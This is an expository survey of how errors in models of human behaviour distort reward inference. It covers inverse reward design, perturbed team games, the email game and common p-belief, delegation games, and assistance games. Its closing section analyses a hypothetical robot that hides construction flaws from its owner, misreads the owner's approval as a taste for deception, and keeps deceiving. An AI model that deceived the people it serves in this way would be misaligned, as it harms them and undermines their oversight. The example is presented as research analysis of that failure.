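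With unlimited data, the proof is short. The score of any parameters is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the assumed model gives to what the person actually did. No model can score lower than the person's real choice probabilities. At the true parameters, the assumed model scores exactly D above that minimum, so the fitted parameters can score at most D lower than the true ones. Log-concavity makes the score rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the fitted parameters, so c/2 times the squared error is at most D.

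In the tea drinker example, if the robot knows that d is between −3 and 3, then c = 0.045. If coffee's convenience adds 0.2 to its pull, D is 0.0042 and the squared error is at most 0.18. The robot infers d = 0.8 instead of 1, so the actual squared error is 0.04.

Strong log-concavity can fail in simple settings. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ.

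The paper also bounds D when the model is wrong about the person's discount factor or beliefs about the dynamics. The bound is proportional to the size of the error, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90, the bound is 3.6. Mistaking a person who has tea 73% of the time for one who has it 27% of the time gives a D of only 0.46.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

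Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of people relate to errors in the reward inferred from their behavior, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In the grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too little about the future, and the program had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. In the game, it had to infer the position of the pad from players who misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning. In both, when the assumed policy was close to people's real policy, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

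The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this imitation into a nearly optimal model in increasing proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model came closer to the imitation of real players.

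In all these experiments, the program inferred a single number. With only one number, there can't be large rewards that nearly cancel, as there were in the shop example, so we can infer little from the results about a reward model with millions of parameters.

### How the two sets of results fit together

The theorems don't contradict each other, partly because they use different measures of error. Suppose the tea drinker prefers tea by only 0.1, and convenience again makes them choose as if coffee were worth 0.2 more. The robot infers a preference for tea of −0.1. The squared error is 0.04, within Hong and colleagues' bound, but the robot has the preference backwards, so the STARC distance is 1, even though serving coffee leaves the person only 0.1 worse off each morning.

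Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of reversal is possible under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Some pairs of reward functions produce almost identical behaviour but rank policies in nearly opposite orders. Requiring the reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't prevent this. For example, tea and coffee could be worth 10.005 and 9.995, or the reverse. Both rewards are large, but the person is almost indifferent, and chooses tea 50.25% of the time in the first case and 49.75% in the second.

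The results also rest on different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and look for the worst case, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one set of parameters. Skalse and Abate object that the parameters are not unique in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues concede that relying on their bound where log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophic inferences without warning.

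Designers are better protected if they can limit the reward to a few features with bounded weights, as long as the true reward has that form. A more flexible class of reward functions is more likely to include the true one, but also the ones that cause problems.

### Misjudging the person's options

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If it had known that they noticed only one packet, it would have learned nothing from the purchase.

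The robot can even infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person who dislikes lava knows of two routes, with five and six squares of lava, and takes the one with five. The robot thinks the options were routes with five, one and zero squares. It starts out thinking that a lava square is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the person, and assumes β = 1. From the person's real options, it would conclude with 73% confidence that they dislike lava. From the options it assumes they had, it concludes with 99.5% confidence that they like lava, because they seem to have picked the route with the most.

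Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of mistaken choice set in small grid worlds. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so a mistake could also help by chance. The median regret was zero for every type. The worst type was that of the lava example, where each set contains options the other lacks and only the robot's contains the best one. Its regret averaged 2.06 and reached as high as 24.7. When the robot's set also included everything the person had considered, the average was 0.23.

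If the best option was in both sets, the average regret was close to zero. The paper proves that it is exactly zero when the person would pick the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be the other way round. Each case where the mistake hurts is then matched by one where it helps equally. Real mistakes may not be symmetric. In a further simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered stopping elsewhere. This mistake gave the robot a very inaccurate belief about the reward and resulted in a regret of 0.67.

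The researchers suggest giving the robot a large set of options, which makes the worst type of mistake less likely, but this is not always enough. In the lava example, the robot is still 98% confident that the person likes lava even after adding the route with six squares to its list. The robot can easily detect one kind of mistake, where the person chooses something that isn't on its list.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

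Writing a reward function is also human behaviour, so a program can interpret it in the same way as other behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function it is given as an observation about what the designer wants. That function is good evidence only about the training situations the designer had in mind.

For example, a designer writes a reward for a delivery cart in a park with paths and grass. The cart loses 1 point for each square of path it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The reward has no term for water, because the park has none. The cart then moves to a park with a pond. An agent that takes the reward literally drives straight through the pond, since it loses no points for crossing water.

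Under inverse reward design, the agent estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under different intentions. The written reward leads to the same behaviour in the first park whether the true penalty for a square of water is 0 or 100, so it provides no evidence about water. If the agent initially gave a 5% chance to a penalty of 100, it still does, and crossing one square of water has an expected penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty of 10 for a detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan in a risk-averse way, giving extra weight to the bad possibilities, which can lead it to take the detour. They report that the approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. The drawback is that the detour is wasted whenever the water turns out to be harmless.

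If the first park had included a pond on the shortest route, the same written reward would be evidence that the designer didn't mind the cart getting wet, because a designer who minded would have seen the cart drive into the pond and changed the reward.

This reasoning depends on a model of how the designer behaves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and picks a proxy whose resulting behaviour is nearly optimal in the training environment. The agent must also know which proxies the designer was choosing from and what behaviour each would have produced. If it is wrong about which proxies were available, it can be misled here too.

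*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting them write a separate reward for each of several environments, such as driving in clear weather and in rain. The program then looks for a true reward that would explain them all. Each of these separate rewards still has to work in its own environment. If the designer tested the cart for an hour, never saw it reach the pond, and so left water out of the reward, the agent will wrongly conclude that water is acceptable.

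## Nearly equal rewards and nearly common knowledge among several agents

A robot that has learned what one person wants may still have to work with other people and other robots. The simplest case is a team game in which the shared reward is common knowledge. In real groups, the players' rewards may differ slightly, or the players may want the same thing without being sure what the others know. Slightly different rewards change each player's incentives only by a small, easily bounded amount, but the group can still end up far from its best outcome. Without common knowledge, players may fail to coordinate even when they all know which joint plan is best.

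### When each player's reward is slightly off

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players, and the next state depends on everyone's actions. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) study a version they call a perturbed Markov team game. Player i receives r(s, a) + ξᵢ(s, a), where s is the state, a is the joint action, r is the team's reward, and ξᵢ is the player's personal part, which is at most k in absolute value.

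Let Ψ(π) be the team's total discounted reward under the joint policy π, and Vᵢ(π) the total for player i. The two rewards differ by at most k at every step, so Vᵢ(π) and Ψ(π) differ by at most k / (1 − γ). Now let player i alone change policy, which turns π into π′. The effect on the player and the effect on the team are each a difference between two totals, so the gap between these effects can be at most twice as large:

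| [Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π)] − [Ψ(π′) − Ψ(π)] | ≤ 2k / (1 − γ).

With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2. If the team's reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its total lies between 0 and 100, so individual and team incentives can differ by at most 2% of that range.

If the players start from the joint policy that is best for the team, no change can raise Ψ, so no player can gain more than 2 by changing policy alone. Game theorists call a joint policy an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε this way, and a Nash equilibrium if ε is zero, so the team's best policy is a 2-equilibrium. The argument is the same as for a single agent trained on a slightly wrong reward. The limit can't be lowered in general, because a team in which only one player's choices matter is equivalent to that single agent.

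Guo and colleagues place such games in a wider framework. A potential function is a function of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as a player's reward when that player alone changes policy. In a team game, the team's total reward is a potential function. In a Markov α-potential game, the two changes may differ by up to α, where α is the smallest error that any suitable function achieves. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game for some α, so the framework is informative only when α is small.

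For perturbed team games, Guo and colleagues prove that α is at most 2k / (1 − γ)², which is 200 in the example. This bound is useless here because no change of policy can alter the team's total by more than 100. The bound is loose because the proof adds up the possible effects of a policy change on later states. The proof's last step uses |Vᵢ − Ψ| ≤ k / (1 − γ), and applying that inequality directly gives the limit of 2. When Guo and colleagues estimated α numerically for a three-player game, it grew far more slowly with the discount factor than their bound does.

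### What the players can learn

A good approximate equilibrium is of little use if the players can't find one. Guo and colleagues measure learning by Nash regret. In each round, they take the largest amount that any player could gain by changing policy alone, and then they average these amounts over all rounds. If every player repeatedly shifts its policy towards actions with higher estimated value, Nash regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

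√(κAN) / (1 − γ)^(9/4) · (C/T + N²α)^(1/4).

N is the number of players, A is the largest number of actions any of them has, C is the range of the potential function, and κ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly different policies visit the states. More training shrinks C/T toward zero, but N²α remains. If α is zero, the players approach an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, the guarantee stops improving at a level that depends on how far their rewards differ.

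That level can be very high, partly because the fourth root of a small number is much larger than the number. For two players with two actions each, γ = 0.99 and α = 2, the formula gives more than 100,000 even with κ at its minimum and the constant left out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, and Nash regret in their experiments was far below the theoretical curve.

In one experiment, 16 players voted repeatedly on a project. Everyone earned a shared reward of 1 if at least half approved, and each player also had personal costs and preferences. Both of the paper's learning methods reached policies under which almost everyone approved when excitement about the project was high, and at least half approved when it was low. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of small differences in reward. The personal rewards were scaled by a setting of 0.1, but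 the formula multiplies that by as much as 10, so one player's personal reward could be as large as the shared one. When excitement was high, 15 of the 16 players also had a personal reason to approve.

Guo and colleagues' theorems assume that players know the long-run value of their actions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) drops this assumption. Each player sees the current state and its own costs but not the other players' actions or policies. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the part of Nash regret that comes from limited data shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they update after every step, it shrinks like T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as many steps.

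Other errors remain however long the players train. They come from α, from biased estimates, and from how strongly one player's action can change the next state. However, α is added to the regret instead of being magnified in games whose potential function is the total discounted value of some reward. The team's total reward has this form, so perturbed team games appear to qualify. If they do, the tighter limit of 2 matters much more than in the earlier theorem.

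### Why an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone

Nash regret measures only what a player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two offices each earn 1 if both adopt a new filing system, 0.2 if both keep the old one, and nothing if they differ. Keeping the old system is an exact equilibrium, since an office that switched alone would lose 0.2. The offices have identical rewards and zero Nash regret, but they earn a fifth of what they could.

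Small differences in reward can make the bad outcome the only exact equilibrium. Suppose two assistants each write half of a document and choose a quality level between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.005. The team's reward is the lower of the two levels. Each assistant receives that reward, but the one that chose the lower level gains 0.01 for saved effort, and the other loses 0.01. So each assistant's reward is always within 0.01 of the team's.

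If both assistants start at 1, either can drop to 0.995, losing 0.005 in quality and gaining 0.01 in effort. The other then does best by dropping to 0.99, and so on down to 0, where neither can gain by changing its choice. This is the structure of the traveller's dilemma. Both choosing 1 is still an approximate equilibrium, because neither assistant can gain more than 0.005 alone. The bound on incentives is correct in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether the team earns 1 or 0, which depends on whether the assistants pursue gains of half a percent.

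*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the causes of such failures. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The table shows the first car's reward, then the second's.

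| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each earns 3. If they split up, they would earn 4 on average. Even if each car's reward matches its passenger's preferences exactly, and each car makes the best choice for its passenger given what the other does, both passengers end up in a traffic jam.

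Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, which run from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares a person's preferences with those of their agent, after removing differences of scale and starting point.
- Individual capability is the share of the attainable reward that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the group's total welfare.
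- Collective capability measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close.

In the example, collective capability is 0 if both cars take the autobahn and 1 if they split up, for instance by taking turns.

The paper proves that a game can have perfect individual alignment and capability, and collective alignment as close to 1 as we like, yet have a single equilibrium that loses almost all the available welfare. The assistants' race to the bottom is a game of this kind. In some other games, every exact equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but if each agent falls slightly short of its best response, these small mistakes can compound and lead to almost the worst outcome.

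A more positive theorem shows that if the agents weight the principals' interests correctly, the principals' total loss is at most the sum of three terms, one for misalignment between people and their agents, one for the agents' individual mistakes, and one for the part of the cooperation gap the agents fail to close. The weights matter because rescaling an agent's reward, which is harmless when it acts alone, can change what a group of cooperating agents does. A car whose reward is ten times its passenger's has the same preferences as the passenger, so it is perfectly aligned individually. But if the cars cooperate to maximise their combined reward, that car always gets the autobahn.

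Sourbut and colleagues also varied one measure at a time in random games with about ten outcomes, keeping the others at 0.9. Alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did, probably because agents can coordinate fairly easily in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate than capability from limited data. Judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which their usual behaviour may never reveal.

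### The email game

Players may agree about the best outcome but lack common knowledge of the situation. The standard example is Rubinstein's 1989 email game. The following story illustrates Rubinstein's result, which Liang proves in full in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022).

Ana and Ben usually eat at a café, which is open on 60% of days. When it is open, each gains 1 if both go there. When it is closed, each gains 1 if both go to the market. Anyone who goes to the market alone loses 2, whether or not the café is open. Neither ever loses anything by going to the café.

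On a day when the café is closed, someone who thinks the other will go to the market with probability q expects a reward of q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2, from going there. Going to the café gives a reward of 0 that day, so going to the market is better only if q is more than 2/3.

Only Ana learns whether the café is open. If it is closed, her computer automatically emails Ben's. Ben's computer confirms receipt, Ana's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of going missing, and the exchange ends when one does. Ana and Ben then each see how many messages their own computer sent. In this example, Ana goes to the café when she knows it is open.

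If Ben has received nothing, either the café is open, which has probability 0.6, or it is closed and Ana's first message was lost, which has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. He is therefore 94% confident that the café is open and that Ana is going there, so he goes there too.

If the café is closed and Ana has sent one message without getting a reply, either her message was lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Ben's reply was lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first explanation is 53% likely, and in that case Ben has received nothing and goes to the café. The chance that he goes to the market is at most 47%, which is less than 2/3, so Ana goes to the café even though she knows it is closed.

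Suppose Ben has received Ana's message, and his computer has sent one reply and received nothing back. He knows the café is closed, but there is a 53% chance that his reply was lost, in which case Ana is in the position just described and will go to the café. So he goes there too. The same reasoning applies at every later stage.

| Player and last message sent | Possible explanations for the silence | Highest possible chance that the other goes to the market |
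|---|---|---|
| Ben, none | Café open, or Ana's first message missing | 6% |
| Ana, first message | Her message missing, or Ben's first reply missing | 47% |
| Ben, first reply | His reply missing, or Ana's second message missing | 47% |
| Ana, second message | Her message missing, or Ben's second reply missing | 47% |

A thousand confirmations would not help, because the exchange always ends with a missing message, and the waiting player always thinks it slightly more likely that the other is one stage behind. More reliable email doesn't help either. If only one message in a thousand is lost, the computers exchange about a thousand messages on average, but the 47% rises only to just under 50%. Under common knowledge that the café is closed, both going to the market would be an equilibrium. Liang therefore describes the result as a discontinuity, because knowledge to any finite depth can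 lead to different behaviour from common knowledge.

The argument depends on the size of the loss from going to the market alone. If that loss were only 0.5, a player would need just 33% confidence that the other would go. Ana could then go whenever she knew the café was closed, and Ben could go whenever he had received a message.

It also depends on who bears the loss. The email game isn't quite a team game, because only a player who goes to the market alone loses anything. If both players instead lose 2 whenever they fail to meet, staying at the café is risky too, since the other may be waiting at the market. On a day when the café is closed, the market then becomes the better choice once a player is 40% confident that the other will go there, so 47% is enough. Ana and Ben can each go to the market as soon as they know about the closure. This earns each of them 0.88 on average, compared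 with 0.6 if they always go to the café and 1 if closures are common knowledge.

More generally, when players receive exactly the same reward and start from the same beliefs, the joint plan with the highest average reward is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, so the plan would not have been the best. As email becomes more reliable, the simple plan's average reward approaches 1. Identical rewards therefore allow Ana and Ben to coordinate almost perfectly without common knowledge, but don't ensure that they do, because always going to the café is also an equilibrium.

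### Common p-belief

Common p-belief, another way to weaken common knowledge, keeps every level of the chain "everyone knows that everyone knows", but players need only believe each level with probability at least p. Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that this preserves coordination if p is close to 1, even when players bear separate losses.

Liang describes an equivalent test that avoids checking infinitely many levels of belief. A fact is common p-belief if some event E has occurred such that, whenever E occurs, every player assigns probability at least p both to E and to the fact.

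In the email game, let E be the event that Ana's first message arrived. Whenever E occurs, Ben is certain of it, and both know that the café is closed. But if Ana has no reply, she gives E only a 47% chance. The closure is therefore common p-belief for p up to 0.47. Choosing a later message doesn't help, because its sender would have the same doubt. The players have almost no doubt at many levels of belief, but the large doubt at one level is enough to prevent common p-belief for any higher p.

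Suppose instead that a loudspeaker announces every closure, and that Ana and Ben each independently have a 95% chance of hearing it. Anyone who hears the announcement is 95% confident that the other heard it too, so when both hear it, the closure is common 0.95-belief. Each then expects to gain 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 by going to the market. Someone who hears nothing is about 97% confident that the café is open and goes there. These choices form an equilibrium, although neither person is ever certain what the other heard. On days when the café is closed, they meet at the market 90% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the chance of hearing the announcement approaches 100%.

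Monderer and Samet prove a general version. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, with p close to 1, players can follow any equilibrium of the game with commonly known payoffs almost all the time, and none of them can gain more than a small amount by departing from it. Players may still settle on a worse equilibrium.

Both the email game and the loudspeaker example assume that Ana and Ben each understand how the other makes decisions. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) examine what happens when people are slightly wrong about others' tastes. In their model, people start with some private information and then learn by watching others, whose actions depend on both their beliefs and their tastes. If everyone is right about the distribution of tastes, they all eventually learn the truth. But an arbitrarily small mistake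 about that distribution can lead everyone to become certain of the same wrong conclusion.

For example, suppose people think that 30% of the public will buy a certain phone regardless of its quality, but the real share is 31%. Early on, sales also reflect what buyers have found out about the phone, so the error hardly matters. Once opinions have settled, sales provide little new information about quality, but they still exceed expectations by one percentage point. Observers attribute this surplus to quality, and because it never goes away, it can eventually outweigh everything they learned at the start. Unlike in the café example, nobody needs to coordinate. The small error does damage because people repeatedly use it to interpret new evidence.

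### How people behave without common knowledge

In 2014, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested whether people distinguish common knowledge from shared knowledge of limited depth. Participants imagined being a butcher or a baker, who could each work separately for a sure profit of 1. If the day's price was high, they could instead earn 1.10 each by making hot dogs together, but anyone who tried this alone earned nothing. As in the market example, trying makes sense only for someone who is at least 91% confident that their partner will try too.

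All participants knew that the price was high, but they differed in what they knew about their partner's knowledge. In one condition, they had no information about what the partner knew. In two others, a messenger gave them one or two further levels of knowledge, such as that the partner knew the price but didn't know that the participant knew it. In the last, a loudspeaker announced the price to both. The price determines the reward for working together, so the experiment varies what people know about each other's knowledge of the reward.

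People tried to cooperate most often after the public announcement and least often with only private knowledge. The two messenger conditions gave similar results. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) compared four models of these choices. In the best-fitting model, a person finds the highest p at which the good price seems to be common p-belief, then tries to cooperate with probability p. This model explains why the two messenger conditions are alike, because the weakest level of belief is equally weak in both. The predictions of a model in which people cooperate only above the 91% threshold were too extreme.

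The evidence for this model is limited. Krafft and colleagues had only four conditions to fit, chose one probability and one reading of the instructions partly because they improved the fit, and had no separate data for testing. The original experiments found that changing the payoffs hardly affected people's choices, even though the payoffs determine how confident a rational player would need to be. People seem to recognise common knowledge without calculating whether something weaker would be enough.

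*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tests whether people see the danger when shared knowledge is deep but finite, using an experiment with 802 participants. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They earn most if both go to the canteen, slightly less if both go to their offices, and far less if they go to different places. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office.

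Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that the colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't rule out that the colleague will arrive at 8:50 and choose the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, as in the email game, and each ten minutes earlier adds a level of shared knowledge.

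Participants nevertheless tried to meet in the canteen even when they had only the shallowest shared knowledge, despite large penalties. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people have great difficulty accepting that shared knowledge can't replace common knowledge. Even two people who use the same rule can incur these penalties. Suppose both go to the canteen if they arrive before some fixed time and to the office otherwise. Of the six possible pairs of neighbouring arrival times, one always has a time on each side of the cutoff. If all pairs are equally likely, the two people separate in a sixth of the rounds, and their chance of avoiding this for ten rounds is only 16%.

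The canteen experiment varies players' knowledge of the reward in a limited sense. Both players know the rules, but someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the colleague may use the canteen. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both may use it, but can't be sure the colleague knows this. The results also qualify the prediction for the email game. If real people treat a few confirmations as good enough, someone who has received several can be more than 2/3 confident that the other player will go to the market. Going there is then sensible, even though it isn't part of the equilibrium in which both players reason perfectly.

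### Trained agents and unfamiliar partners

Agents trained together can learn to use common knowledge. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents acting independently often have to ignore useful information, because acting on it would make them less predictable to their teammates. Their method bases joint decisions on information that every agent involved can tell they all share. For example, two robots that see each other and know each other's field of view have common knowledge of the objects that both can see.

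The method first has the whole group divide into pairs, using what is common knowledge among all its members. Each pair then either picks a joint action, using the pair's common knowledge, or lets its two members decide separately, each using everything it has seen. Deciding separately lets them use more information but makes coordination harder. All the agents run the same calculation with the same random numbers, so they reach the same joint decision without exchanging messages.

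In a simple test game, these agents did better than agents trained separately and better than agents that could act only on information available to the whole group. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues added noise to the observations, so that the agents could only estimate what was common knowledge, performance declined gradually. The method also outperformed two leading algorithms of the time in battles in the video game StarCraft II. The gradual decline resembles the loudspeaker example more than the email game, but unlike Ana and Ben, the agents all received the same reward and had trained together. The experiments varied only the agents' knowledge of the situation and did not test uncertainty about the reward.

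Agents that haven't trained together can also misunderstand each other, even when they share a reward. In the card game Hanabi, the players share one score and everyone knows the rules, but an agent may have learned with its usual partner that a certain hint means "play your newest card". A new partner may take the same hint to mean something else. Researchers call the ability to work with such partners zero-shot coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević et al., 2025) tests this ability in Hanabi with artificial partners trained to imitate human players. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha et al. (2025) trained agents, each with only one partner, on a very large number of different cooperative tasks. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods, which suggests that varied tasks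 can teach general habits of cooperation.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe et al., 2025) tested language models in several games with a shared score, including Hanabi. The models coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by reinforcement learning did, but they struggled when success depended on working out what a partner believed or intended. The models were from around GPT-4's generation, so current ones may do better.

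All three studies vary conventions but keep the shared reward common knowledge. An agent could do well in all of them and still fail in the email game, where Ana and Ben understand each other's options perfectly but neither can be sure enough that the other will act on what they both know.

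## Assistance games, where only the person knows the objective

An assistance game is a team game in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. A household robot, for example, may exist only to help its owner and still not know what the owner wants. This puts it in a harder position than a Hanabi player, who knows what earns points. The person and the machine never compete, which seems to give the machine a reason to learn, ask questions and accept correction, but whether it does depends on what else the two have in common.

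### What the players have in common

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a person and a robot. The starting state and a reward parameter θ come from a known prior distribution, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both observe the state s, choose actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward, R(s, a, a′; θ), where a is the person's action and a′ is the robot's.

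Only the person knows the value of θ. The rest of the setup is common knowledge between the two players: which states and actions are possible, how the world responds to their actions, how the reward depends on θ, what the prior is, and that both players are trying to maximise the person's reward.

Finding the best pair of policies also requires assuming that the players can agree on their strategies before the person learns θ. The problem is then much easier than most team games with private information. A single planner could solve it by tracking the world's state and the robot's belief about θ, and the robot can ignore the rest of the history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

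### How the person communicates

One of their examples shows why the agreement matters. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. The person's own two items are worth the most, 1.02, if both are staples. A robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward then infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it as the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the person is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items lose 0.02 in value, and the robot's gain 4.1.

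*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if they simply pursue the reward, and pedagogic if they choose actions that teach a robot what the reward is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, as most inverse reinforcement learning does, while a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

In one illustration, a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable, starting from a probability of 0.5 that it is. If the grass is acceptable, a literal person chooses between grass and pavement at random, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement. After seeing the person on the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal still assigns a probability of one in three that the grass is acceptable, while a robot that assumes the person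 is pedagogic is certain that it isn't.

The robot can now take a shortcut across the grass, which gains 3 if the grass is acceptable and loses 1 if it isn't. A one-in-three chance that the grass is acceptable is enough for the literal robot to take the shortcut. The table gives the average reward for each pairing.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
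| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The two mismatched pairs are not equally bad. A literal robot with a pedagogic person earns 1.00, and a pedagogic robot with a literal person earns 0.75. Milli and Dragan prove that the first of these mismatches is never worse than the second in any game with a shared reward. Their proof takes three steps:

- The literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with the pedagogic robot's can't help a literal person.
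- A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because teaching that robot is the point of their behaviour.
- The pedagogic robot's policy is the best response to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot.

The result follows from the first two steps together. They also show that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not that it is the better choice whenever designers are unsure about people. In the park, the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than a third of people are teaching.

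To test the theorem, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person walked through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles. The robot then had to guess the reward function from the route.

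As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the pedagogic model assumes.

Part of the reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those with a reason to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

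Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people better can make the robot's inferences worse. Their counterexample works with any two rewards and three behaviours. Suppose that three of nine shoppers care about price and six about quality. Two of the price shoppers go to a discount shop and one to a supermarket. Two of the quality shoppers go to the supermarket and four to a delicatessen. One model predicts these shares exactly. Another wrongly predicts that two thirds of the quality shoppers will go to the supermarket, so it gives the recorded choices only a quarter of the probability that the first model does.

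The robot must infer what each shopper cares about, and it initially assumes that the two groups are the same size. Only the choice of the supermarket is ambiguous. With the accurate model, the robot gives even odds that a supermarket shopper cares about quality. With the inaccurate model, it gives odds of two to one, which match the actual shoppers, since two of the three who went there cared about quality. The robot therefore assigns the full set of correct answers a probability of 12.5% with the accurate model and 14.8% with the inaccurate one.

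The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to cancel an error in the prior. With the right group sizes, the accurate model would do just as well. The example shows that correcting one of the robot's assumptions can make it perform worse if others remain wrong.

### When the person does not play optimally

The best pair of policies also depends on the person always making the best choice for their reward. A robot that relies on this can misread a person's mistakes as preferences, and may even cause those mistakes.

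Suppose a robot builds houses, and after each one the owner either approves it or has it torn down. If the robot leaves its work visible, the house is sound 80% of the time and worth 10, and the owner has the others torn down. The robot can instead hide every flaw. It considers two possible reward functions equally likely. Under one, an approved house with hidden flaws is worth −100. Under the other, the owner enjoys being deceived, and such a house is worth 11. A torn-down house is worth 0 under both.

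An owner who always played optimally would tear down a deceptive house in the first case and approve it in the second, so deception looks like a safe experiment to the robot. Building three houses openly is worth 24 on average. If the robot hides the flaws in the first house and the owner approves it, the robot expects to build two more deceptive houses, for a total of 33. If the owner demolishes it, the robot expects to build two open houses, for a total of 16. The average is 24.5, so the robot tries deception.

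A real owner who hates deception doesn't notice the flaws and approves the house. The robot becomes certain that the owner enjoys being deceived and hides the flaws in the other two houses too, for a total of −300.

A better model of people would prevent this. If the robot assumed that an owner who hates deception fails to notice it 90% of the time, hiding the flaws in one house would have an expected value of −39.5. The owner's approval would also be weak evidence, raising the probability that the owner enjoys deception from 50% to just 53%. The definition of an assistance game allows such a model, since a robot can compute its best response to any fixed model of the person, including a model of somebody who is easily fooled.

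This reply is right about the example, but the repair works because the designers knew which weakness to include in the model. If the model leaves out some other way of misleading the owner, the robot can make the same mistake there. The game lets the robot use knowledge about human error, but the designers have to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

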